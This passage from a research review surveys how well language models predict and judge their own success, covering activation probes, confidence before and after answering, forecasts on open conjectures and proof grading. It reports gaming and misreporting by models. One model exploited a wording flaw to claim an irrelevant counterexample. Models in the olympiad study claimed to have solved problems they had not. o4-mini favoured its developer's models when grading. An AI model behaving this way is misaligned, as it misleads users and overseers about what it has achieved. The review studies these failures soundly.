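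The Olympic questions fit the theory less well. Naming the winner of an event is a matter of recall, yet the probe's average AUROC on these questions was only about 0.67.

The GSM8K result also has a major limitation, because the models apparently could not write out their working. The three solved examples in their instructions each went straight from the problem to a boxed number. The six models got only 11% to 44% of the problems right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports 69% on the same benchmark for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a smaller model than any of the six, when it could write out its steps. The probe therefore had to predict whether a model would succeed without written steps, which is not how people would normally use a language model for such problems.

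The models did have an advance signal for word problems, but it lay along a different direction from the one the trivia probe used. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on GSM8K itself, it classified the outcomes with 65% to 67% accuracy, where guessing seems to score 50%. The trivia probe scored 67% to 75% on trivia, so the gap between the two subjects is small when each has its own probe.

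### When the model can write out its steps

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics from the start and let the models write out full solutions. Each probe used only the model's activations from reading the problem. It predicted whether the most common of the model's five answers would be right, which is less affected by luck than whether a single answer is right. The table shows AUROC for four of the models, one of which ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

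| Model | Trained and tested on MATH | Trained and tested on GSM8K | Trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.844 | 0.762 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.846 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| Qwen 7B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 0.739 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.850 | 0.629 | 0.725 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.860 | 0.686 | 0.692 |

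On the competition problems in MATH, these probes did about as well as the trivia probe did on trivia. So, at least with the right training data, a probe can predict before the first step whether a derivation will succeed.

Much of that signal is probably the difficulty of the problem. A classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.76 to 0.78 on MATH, most of the way from chance to the probe's score. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing Before Saying* that activations gave a similarly small advantage over text. They tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Before the model had written any tokens, their probe predicted whether its solution would be right with 60% to 76% accuracy. BERT, an older language model given only the text, scored 2 to 7 points lower.

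Lugoloobi and colleagues also used a probe on a model's activations to predict how hard students found problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students. These predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with only 0.40 to 0.64 for predictions of the model's own success rate. Some of the difference is noise, because the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B came from just five attempts per problem. But it also fits Moran and Whiting's finding that models are better at judging which questions are hard in general than which ones they will fail. The probe still predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, so it picks up some difficulty specific to the model.

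If derivations are hard to judge in advance because the model hasn't written the steps yet, longer reasoning should make success harder to predict. This happened on the AMC problems, where GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 60% at low effort to 84% at high effort, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Lugoloobi and colleagues emphasise a bigger fall in average AUROC, from 0.78 to 0.64, but that average includes a set of 30 problems on which the model made only two errors at high effort. On MATH, the AUROC didn't fall.

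With more effort, the model solves many of the AMC problems that look hard. The fall on these problems may also occur because the remaining errors are slips that nobody could have foreseen. The missing information may appear only once the model starts to reason. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balances the difficulty of the problems and reports that a signal of coming success emerges within the first few tokens of reasoning.

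### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

A mathematician who wants to know which problems to give a model will ask it rather than use a probe. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tried this with research problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for open problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or by counterexample. On 12 August 2026, it listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes, and gave a probability for each. Half the conjectures were obscure and half were moderately well known. The model then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web searches, numerical calculations and several copies running in parallel.

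The researchers left 13 problems out of their main analysis. Eight were no longer open when the model gave its forecasts, including two that it had solved while drawing up the list. Three turned out not to make a clear true-or-false claim. In the last two, the model had exploited a mistake in the wording. One of these stated that, for a range of values of a parameter $a$, every solution of a certain equation must have a simple form. At $a=0$ the equation imposes no condition, so a counterexample is easy to find, but it has no bearing on the intended conjecture.

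Every solution that counted has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Lean's library lacks some of the geometry involved, so several of these proofs assume certain geometric facts and prove the rest. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the conjecture it represents. To test this, one model translated each formal statement back into English and another compared the translation with the original conjecture.

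The forecasts averaged 0.617, which would mean about 54 solutions among the remaining 87 problems. The model solved nine.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

These forecasts were very poor probability estimates. Their Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% on every problem or the score of about 0.09 for forecasting 10%. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, so the model had usually given a higher forecast to a problem it solved than to one it didn't.

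These results are consistent because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Someone who knew the model's record could correct most of the overconfidence by reading a forecast in the 80s as roughly 40% and one in the 50s as roughly 5%. The order was useful even without that correction. The 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more included four of the nine that the model solved, whereas 17 problems picked at random would have included about two.

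Nine solutions are a small sample, and they weren't independent. Two came from one pair of linked problems and three from another linked group. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5. The researchers also can't show that the model put equal effort into every problem. If it worked harder on the ones it had rated highly, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling.

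The only unsolved problem that the model had given a 90% chance of solving came down to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove. It reduced another, which it had rated at 85%, to the signs of two explicit expressions and got no further. Khaitan and colleagues write that, in its confidence estimates, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. This error would be expected if the model can predict the first steps of a derivation but not the last.

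### What the 50% cut-off hides

The list contains only problems that the model rated at 50% or more, so we don't know how accurate its lower forecasts would have been. It might have given many hopeless problems a 2% chance and been right about nearly all of them. Including such problems would probably have raised the AUROC, because it is easier to spot hopeless problems than to rank promising ones.

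The cut-off also makes the overconfidence look worse than it may be in general. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 950 hard open problems and a 60% chance of solving each of 50 easier ones. It estimates these chances correctly, except that it gives 60% to one in ten of the hard problems. A list of every problem it rates at 60% would then contain the 50 easier problems and 95 hard ones, and the model would solve about 24% of them on average. It would look overconfident by 36 points, although its average error over all 1,000 problems is only about 5 points.

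This can't explain everything in the real data, because even the best-performing band fell far short of its forecasts. But the 51-point gap comes from problems the model chose for itself, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of the model's overconfidence about mathematics in general.

The forecasts may also have relied partly on attempts to solve the problems, since the model solved two of them while making the list. Reasoning models often solve a problem when asked only whether they could.

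### Tasks that combine several skills

A model might judge each of its skills fairly well and still misjudge a task that needs two of them. If it has a 75% chance of getting each part right, and the parts are independent, it has a 56% chance of getting both right. A model that reports its confidence in one part as its confidence in the whole task will therefore be overconfident.

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested how well models predict their own success on 112 tasks, each combining two of eight domains such as arithmetic, logic, factual knowledge and social reasoning. In a separate conversation, each model rated its confidence that it would answer the task correctly from 0 to 100. All 16 models were overconfident, with average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%.

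Wang's main measure is the compositional calibration error, which compares a model's error on combined tasks with its error in a single domain:

$$\text{CCE}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Bigl(\bigl|\hat p_{t}-\text{Acc}_{t}\bigr|-\bigl|\hat p_{a}-\text{Acc}_{a}\bigr|\Bigr)$$

Here $\hat p_t$ and $\text{Acc}_t$ are the predicted and actual accuracy on combined task $t$, and $\hat p_a$ and $\text{Acc}_a$ are the same quantities for the task's main domain alone. The values ranged from 0.434 to 0.758, and Wang concludes that models can't combine what they know about their separate skills.

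The formula may exaggerate the problem. If Wang had the model attempt each task only once, $\text{Acc}_t$ would be 0 or 1, while accuracy in a domain is an average over many questions. A perfectly calibrated model could then still score badly. For example, a model that is 50% confident on tasks it solves half the time would be off by 0.5 on every one of them. If its single-domain error were zero, its compositional error would be 0.5, which is within the range Wang found. The simple gap between confidence and accuracy is stronger evidence.

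Tasks that combined arithmetic and logic had one of the smallest errors of the 28 pairs, at 0.249, so formal reasoning doesn't appear to be a particular weakness in these results. Tasks that combined language and social reasoning had the largest error, at 0.728. Each pair had only about four tasks, though, so a couple of unusually hard ones could change a pair's ranking considerably.

Results are similar for computer tasks that require many actions in a row. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to solve. On tasks with several steps, some leading models became more overconfident as they worked. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports overconfidence of 13 to 38 points on one set of command-line tasks and 15 to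 41 on a harder one. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rate fell, which is another example of the hard-easy effect.

Forecasts are also of little use if a model doesn't act on them. In another of Wang's experiments, models could attempt a task or pass it on. They attempted and failed 60% of the parts that fell in their weak domains, and showing them their own scores by domain made no difference. The rate fell to 14% when an outside rule took those parts away from the models, but this drop is largely a result of the design, because the rule stopped the models from attempting them.

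### Forecasts in natural science

Comparable forecasts are harder to find in natural science. The closest are probably those collected from 15 models for *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Its 405 questions are about the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and each includes a description of the set-up and the measurements. The experiments all came from papers published after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned the results in training, and the models couldn't search the web.

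Each model predicted the result and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It also rated feasibility, meaning how well someone could predict the result by reasoning, without running the experiment. The models gave these ratings along with their predictions, so the ratings aren't strictly measures of confidence in advance. But feasibility comes close, because it is a judgment about the question and not about a particular answer.

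The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and human experts got about 20%. A model's accuracy stayed near 20% however feasible it rated the question, while the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible.

Sehwag and colleagues found that the models were more accurate on questions that experts had rated as more feasible, which is evidence that the results were not simply unpredictable for a model. The experts could tell which questions were easier for the models, but the models' own ratings hardly reflected the difference. Extra background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average and left their confidence roughly unchanged.

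The experts' 80% probably rests on a small part of the benchmark. With an overall accuracy of about 20%, they can't have given the top rating to more than roughly a fifth of the questions. They also had the advantage of answering only in their own specialities. Even so, the models' ratings are better evidence of weak self-monitoring in science than the calibration results on exam questions, because ratings that don't track accuracy show poor discrimination, not just overconfidence.

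The benchmark contains only science, so it is weaker evidence on whether models judge themselves worse in science than in other subjects. Predicting the result of a new experiment is also very different from answering an MMLU science question, whose answer the model may well have read. Moran and Whiting collected advance forecasts on scientific programming tasks, but a model can understand the science and still fail those tasks because of a programming mistake.

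## Does working through a problem help a model judge its answer?

After a model solves a problem in writing, it can reread the solution and may find a mistake before saying how confident it is. But every step may look sound, and small chances of error add up over a long solution. If each of ten steps independently has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 74%.

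How well a model's confidence separates right solutions from wrong ones depends on how well the model spots wrong steps. Suppose it rereads all ten steps of a solution, doubts half of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones, and reports low confidence if it doubts any step. Its AUROC will be about 0.74, and 86% of the solutions it doesn't doubt will be right. If it doubts wrong steps no more often than right ones, its AUROC will be 0.5, however many times it rereads. That could easily happen, because the misunderstanding that caused a wrong step can also make the step look right.

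### Confidence before and after answering

The simplest test is to ask a model for its confidence before and after it works through a problem. In *Beyond Calibration*, the study that compared English and Marathi questions, Kale gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 750 trivia questions, 500 problems that users had posted on a mathematics website, and 400 logic puzzles. Kale first asked each model to state its chance of success without attempting the problem. The model then worked through the problem in writing. Finally, it saw the question and its own answer and stated the chance that the answer was right.

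| Model | Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

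After answering, both models were better at distinguishing their correct answers from their incorrect ones in mathematics than in trivia. The difference is 0.145 for GPT-5.4, about twice its margin of error, and 0.088 for Claude, slightly less than its margin of error.

Calibration gives the opposite ranking, as both models had a higher ECE in mathematics than in trivia. Difficulty could again explain this. If GPT-5.4 was overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE of 0.381 before answering means it solved at most 62% of the mathematics problems.

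So models can sometimes monitor themselves in formal reasoning. The atlas used a prompt without reasoning, and its low score for formal reasoning may not apply when models write out their working. But the working can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 already had an AUROC of 0.719 in mathematics before it had solved anything. Perhaps the mathematics problems varied more in difficulty than the trivia questions, which would make them easier to rank. The study has no law or medicine questions, so we can't tell whether mathematics would still come below the professional subjects.

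GPT-5.4's advance confidence is also a problem for the idea that failed recall leaves a clearer trace than failed reasoning. If that were true, advance confidence should be most reliable for trivia, but GPT-5.4's was least reliable there.

Answering the problem clearly improved discrimination only for Claude in mathematics, where its AUROC rose from chance level to 0.791. In logic, Claude's AUROC fell by 0.072. Kale suggests that long reasoning can create false certainty, but a fall of this size could also be due to chance.

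Kale limited each output to 450 tokens, or roughly 340 words, which makes the mathematics and logic results harder to interpret because some solutions may have stopped before reaching an answer. A model can judge an unfinished solution to be wrong without checking its reasoning, so the limit could have raised the after-answer AUROC in mathematics.

### The same comparison in smaller models

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using three question sets for each subject. Neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total, so differences in difficulty are less of a problem than usual.

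The table shows the average AUROC over the five models, for stated confidence and for a linear probe.

| Questions | Stated, before | Stated, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

For every model in every subject, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when the model gave it after answering rather than before, but the average gain was only about 0.04. The gain was smallest in mathematics. After answering, four of the five models distinguished right from wrong answers better on factual questions than in mathematics, the reverse of the result for GPT-5.4 and Claude.

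Model size might explain part of this. In mathematics, answering raised the probe's AUROC by 0.07 to 0.11 for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, depending on which layer the probe read. For Qwen3-7B, the change was never more than 0.03. A weak model may write out its working without being able to tell whether that working is any good.

The paper also has figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but nearly all of them match those in *Beyond Calibration*, so they don't count as a second test. The main exception is Claude's ECE in logic after answering, which is 0.27 in this paper and 0.472 in *Beyond Calibration*, so it is unclear whether answering made Claude's calibration in logic better or worse. The fall in Claude's AUROC is the same in both papers.

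Some of what the after-answer probe detects is already present before the model answers, so it doesn't come from the working. Kale trained another predictor to reproduce that probe's scores using only the activations from before the model answered. Its AUROC was 0.73 on factual questions, 0.70 in logic and 0.65 in mathematics, which closes more than half of the gap between the before-answer and after-answer probes in each subject. A predictor trained on one subject gave no consistent benefit in another.

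### Training a model to give both kinds of confidence

A model's confidence before solving a problem should have a different target from its confidence after answering, because only the latter can depend on the particular solution. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to state both, using mathematics problems with numerical answers. They rewarded the confidence stated before solving for matching the share of sampled attempts that succeeded, and the confidence stated after answering for matching whether that particular answer was right.

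Two of their comparison models are even more useful here. Both learned to match their confidence to the share of successful attempts, but one stated it before reasoning and the other after answering. The table shows the AUROC for each model.

| Questions | 7B, before | 7B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (BigMathDigits) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
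| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Confidence estimates were better after answering than before in all eight cases. The biggest gains were in trivia, where there is little to work out. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from seeing the answer rather than from checking the steps. A model may be unable to predict whether it will recall a capital city, but it may identify a doubtful name once it has written one.

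The table probably exaggerates the benefit for the 30B model, whose advance confidence in mathematics was almost the same for every problem. Finlay and colleagues found that this kind of training can reduce advance confidence to a handful of values. All attempts at a problem share one target, so the reward for advance confidence varies little between them and has little effect compared with the other rewards. They avoided this in their own method by first training advance confidence alone.

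Models that reason in writing can still be poor at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, as developers commonly do when training reasoning models, the 7B model's AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50 in mathematics, from 0.58 to 0.50 on GPQA, and from 0.76 to 0.67 in trivia. The final scores roughly follow the atlas's pattern, with mathematics and science at the bottom. The 30B model ended near 0.5 on all four question sets.

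With their full method, the after-answer AUROC was about 0.80 in mathematics for both models, and 0.81 and 0.86 in trivia. So a model can learn to judge its mathematics answers about as well as its trivia answers, at least when the training problems are mathematical. The AUROC on GPQA remained lower, at 0.59 for the 7B model and 0.73 for the 30B model. But GPQA is multiple-choice, so some right answers are lucky guesses that a model has no way to recognise.

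The second confidence value was usually close to the first. Outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points when its answer was wrong.

### Overconfidence and longer reasoning

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, ran OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, longer reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On the science questions in GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, which tests recall, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration got worse.

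The harm was clearest on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, and the rise means that the models became more confident in wrong answers, perhaps because the extra reasoning supported the same mistake.

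This doesn't show that longer reasoning makes discrimination worse. If confidence in right answers also rose by 7 points, the AUROC would stay about the same. Mei and colleagues measured only calibration. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence estimates than other models.

Mei and colleagues also had a fresh copy of each model read the reasoning and give a new confidence in the original answer. Neutral instructions made calibration slightly worse on average, while instructions to look for flaws improved it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini improved, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. As with confidence training, the improvements may come from models lowering their confidence in every answer rather than finding real flaws.

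*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also provides some evidence from climate science and health. The researchers took 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists label their confidence in a finding from low to very high. The researchers hid the labels and asked models to guess them. They also asked models how strong the evidence is that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

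Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the climate labels correctly without reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% with up to 192 tokens of reasoning, fell to 35.7% with 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, the margin of error is 5 to 6 points, so the rise may not be real. Overconfidence changed more. The model overstated the scientists' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens. On the cancer questions, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

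But this tests how well a model estimates scientists' confidence, not how well it judges its own answers. A model could badly overestimate the scientists' confidence and still identify which of its estimates were likely to be wrong. The estimates also depend heavily on having the right information. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could search the web, its accuracy on the climate statements rose to 88.3%, probably because it could find the reports with the labels still attached.

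### Signals inside the reasoning

Reasoning models often reach one answer, write something like "wait" and then try another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations indicate which of these intermediate answers are correct. They split the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model extract the answer from each part and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier on the activations at the end of each part. In many cases a linear probe was enough to predict whether the answer was correct.

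The table shows the AUROC for an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes distinguished right intermediate answers from wrong ones fairly well in mathematics. They did worse in logic, even when trained on it. The probe trained on logic did better on all three mathematics sets than on logic, although its scores on the mathematics sets were badly calibrated. The logic set, KnowLogic, is multiple-choice, so faulty reasoning can still lead to the right option, which may explain some of the difference.

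In the two studies by Kale, mathematics also came out ahead of logic for six of the seven models when they stated their confidence after answering. "Formal reasoning" may therefore be too broad a category, since mathematics seems easier for a model to judge than logic puzzles once it has written out its working.

The probe became more accurate as the model worked through a problem. On MATH its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt, 69% halfway and 79% at the end, with most of the later improvement coming in the last tenth, just before the answer. Part of the probe's success could come from detecting easy problems, since most right answers come from problems that the model finds easy. But a problem's difficulty doesn't change during an attempt, so the working must also add information that wasn't there at the start.

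The models don't make full use of this information, and kept reasoning after reaching answers that the probe could already identify as correct from their activations. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough in an intermediate answer, the models used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. The signal of correctness was much weaker in an ordinary Llama model of the same size, so training on long reasoning may help create it.

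### Grading proofs

A proof is a harder test than a numerical answer because every step must be correct. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 reasoning models the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and added five more later, including the four that scored highest. Human experts marked the proofs out of 42. The best model averaged 12.6 and most scored 2 or less, yet the models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't produce a rigorous proof.

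Three of the models also marked all the proofs, including their own, with the help of a marking scheme and a correct solution.

| Marker | Own proofs, human score | Own proofs, model's score | Other models' proofs, human score | Other models' proofs, model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 5.0 | 18.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 4.9 | 17.5 |

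Claude and o3-mini gave their own proofs far too many points, but they overscored other models' proofs by almost as much. Their main problem was therefore that they missed mistakes in proofs generally, not just in their own. The o4-mini model graded more accurately but favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer, giving them 41.3% more points than the human scores would justify.

These models are now old, and later work shows that training can fix much of the problem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate model, trained to verify proofs, could easily find flaws. They then changed the reward. For output in the right format, it was

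$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof (0, 0.5 or 1), $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ rates whether the flaws it describes are real. A model that writes a worthless proof gets no reward if it calls the proof perfect, but up to 0.24 if it describes the flaws accurately. A perfect proof that the model recognises as such gets 1. Training therefore rewards the model for admitting its mistakes, but rewards it more for fixing them.

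Shao and colleagues tested the result on 31 problems that countries had proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model produced 32 proofs of each, and the ones it rated highest were significantly better than the average. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain this, because the model was comparing attempts at the same problem. But the verifier used to train the model also judged the proofs, so some of the agreement between them came from training. Human experts checked the best proofs from a longer search on competition problems. The model had fully solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition, and on problems it hadn't fully solved, it usually identified real flaws in its proofs.

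Models are still less reliable than expert markers. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 olympiad problems to create 48 flawed proofs. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts' marks as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The study tests only the ability to find mistakes, which self-monitoring also requires, because the models didn't write the proofs themselves. When MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, marked proofs from the 2026 olympiad, it took the lowest score from three model judges because such judges tend to be too generous, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). The team also reviewed every solution by hand.

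*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a much better result. An automatic marker's average scores for 14 models had a correlation of 0.96 with human scores on a basic set of proof problems and 0.93 on an advanced set. But averages over many proofs hide mistakes on individual proofs. A marker that gave every proof two extra points would have a perfect correlation, and one that made large random errors could come close. The paper recommends that humans check individual marks.

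A model can judge its answers very differently after working through a problem, as the 100 conjectures in geometric analysis show. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra made optimistic forecasts but failed on 78 of the 87 valid problems. In 75 of those cases, it ended with partial progress and didn't claim a solution, and other researchers settled the remaining three. The model had substantial help in avoiding false claims. Khaitan and colleagues accepted a claimed solution only after a separate copy of the model had checked it, and every accepted proof also had to pass a computer check in Lean. They don't report how many claims the checking copy rejected, so the model's first judgments may have been much less accurate.

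### Physics and chemistry

Comparable work in the natural sciences is rare, and there seem to be no studies of models grading their own physics derivations. In chemistry, the closest study is *ReLM* (2023), in which language models predicted the results of reactions and gave a confidence score. Their high-confidence predictions were right significantly more often than their low-confidence ones. The models are now very old, and the study didn't compare confidence before and after reasoning.

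For now the best evidence comes from GPQA, which mixes physics, chemistry and biology. On GPQA, longer reasoning improved calibration, and a model's confidence after answering distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its confidence before answering. Answers might still turn out to be harder to judge in physics than in mathematics. A physics solution can have correct algebra and still be wrong because it ignores friction or treats a gas as ideal when it isn't. Rereading the steps would not reveal that mistake unless the model also questioned the assumption behind them.

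## How much depends on the answer format and the confidence question?

In a test of self-monitoring, a model answers an exam question and a question about how sure it is of its answer. The exam question may be multiple-choice, or it may require a short answer or a full proof. The confidence question may require a number from 0 to 100, a yes or no, a decision to keep or withdraw the answer, or a bet. The format of either question can change how well the model's confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones.

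Cacioli's atlas used four answer options and a 0–100 confidence scale in every subject, so the format can explain the gap between subjects only if it helps or hurts some of them more than others.

### Guesses, elimination and calculation slips

A model that has no idea of the answer can still get a multiple-choice question right. These lucky guesses lower AUROC, because they add right answers with low confidence. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest. It always reports high confidence when it knows and low confidence when it guesses. Its self-knowledge is perfect, but its AUROC is

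$$1-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-k)/m}{k+(1-k)/m}$$

The second fraction is the share of right answers that are lucky guesses. If the model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, one in seven of its right answers is lucky and the AUROC is 0.93. If it had to write its own answers, its guesses would almost never be right and the AUROC would be close to 1.

Elimination makes lucky guesses more common. If the same model can rule out two options whenever it is unsure, its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but its AUROC falls to 0.875. Elimination can also make confidence more precise, since a model that has narrowed the choice to two options has a good reason to report 50%. *CritiCal* (2025) found that on multiple-choice questions, models' confidence in their specific answer had a better ECE and AUROC than their uncertainty about the question as a whole, and it attributes this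 to elimination. On open-ended questions, the uncertainty rating had the better ECE. The two formats came from different benchmarks, though, so the questions themselves may have caused the difference.

The wrong options can also affect how well a model judges its answer. Suppose a physics question asks for the kinetic energy of a 1,000-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres per second. The answer is half the mass times the square of the speed, or 200,000 joules. Forgetting the half gives 400,000, and an exam writer who knows this will probably make 400,000 one of the options. A model that makes this mistake will find its result on the list, which seems to confirm it. If the model makes a less common mistake and gets 370,000, the lack of a matching option is a sign that the result is wrong.

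In law, the options might instead remind the model of a rule it failed to recall. For example, a model asked whether a buyer can enforce a spoken agreement to sell a house may not recall that such contracts normally have to be in writing, then recognise the rule when it appears in one of the options. Wrong options in law exams can also state common misunderstandings, but they seldom confirm a result that the model has calculated for itself.

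Slips could have a large effect on AUROC. Suppose a model works out 80 of 100 answers correctly and makes slips in the other 20. It reports high confidence if its result is among the answer options, and otherwise guesses and reports low confidence. Its AUROC is 0.97 if none of the 20 wrong results is among the options, 0.65 if 12 are, and 0.5 if all 20 are.

No study seems to have measured this effect. It may have been weaker in the atlas, where the prompt asked for just a letter and a number, so most models had no written calculation to compare with the options.

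Proofs avoid all of these problems, because there is no list of options and guessing the right conclusion earns few marks. But there seem to be no experiments that measure a model's confidence on the same problem posed both as a multiple-choice question and as a proof.

### The same questions with and without options

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave six models 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice. It had no options the first time, and the other time it chose from the right answer and three wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had written.

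| Model | Accuracy without options | Accuracy with options | ECE without options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 65% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 47% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 45% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 46% | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 44% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

The options seem to improve calibration greatly by raising the models' accuracy towards their confidence, which was about the same in both formats. If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is 80–86% without options and 77–82% with them.

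Guessing explains part of the rise in accuracy. GPT-4o mini got 8% right without options, so random guesses on the rest would have raised its score to about 31%. It got 47%, so it must also have recognised some right answers or ruled out some wrong ones. Chhikara doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether the options made the models better at spotting their errors.

The results might depend on which wrong options a question offers. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options written by models resemble one another but not those written by people. The models' options overlapped most on SciQ, a set of science questions, perhaps because those questions have fewer plausible wrong answers. If so, the options could make guessing easier in science than in other subjects.

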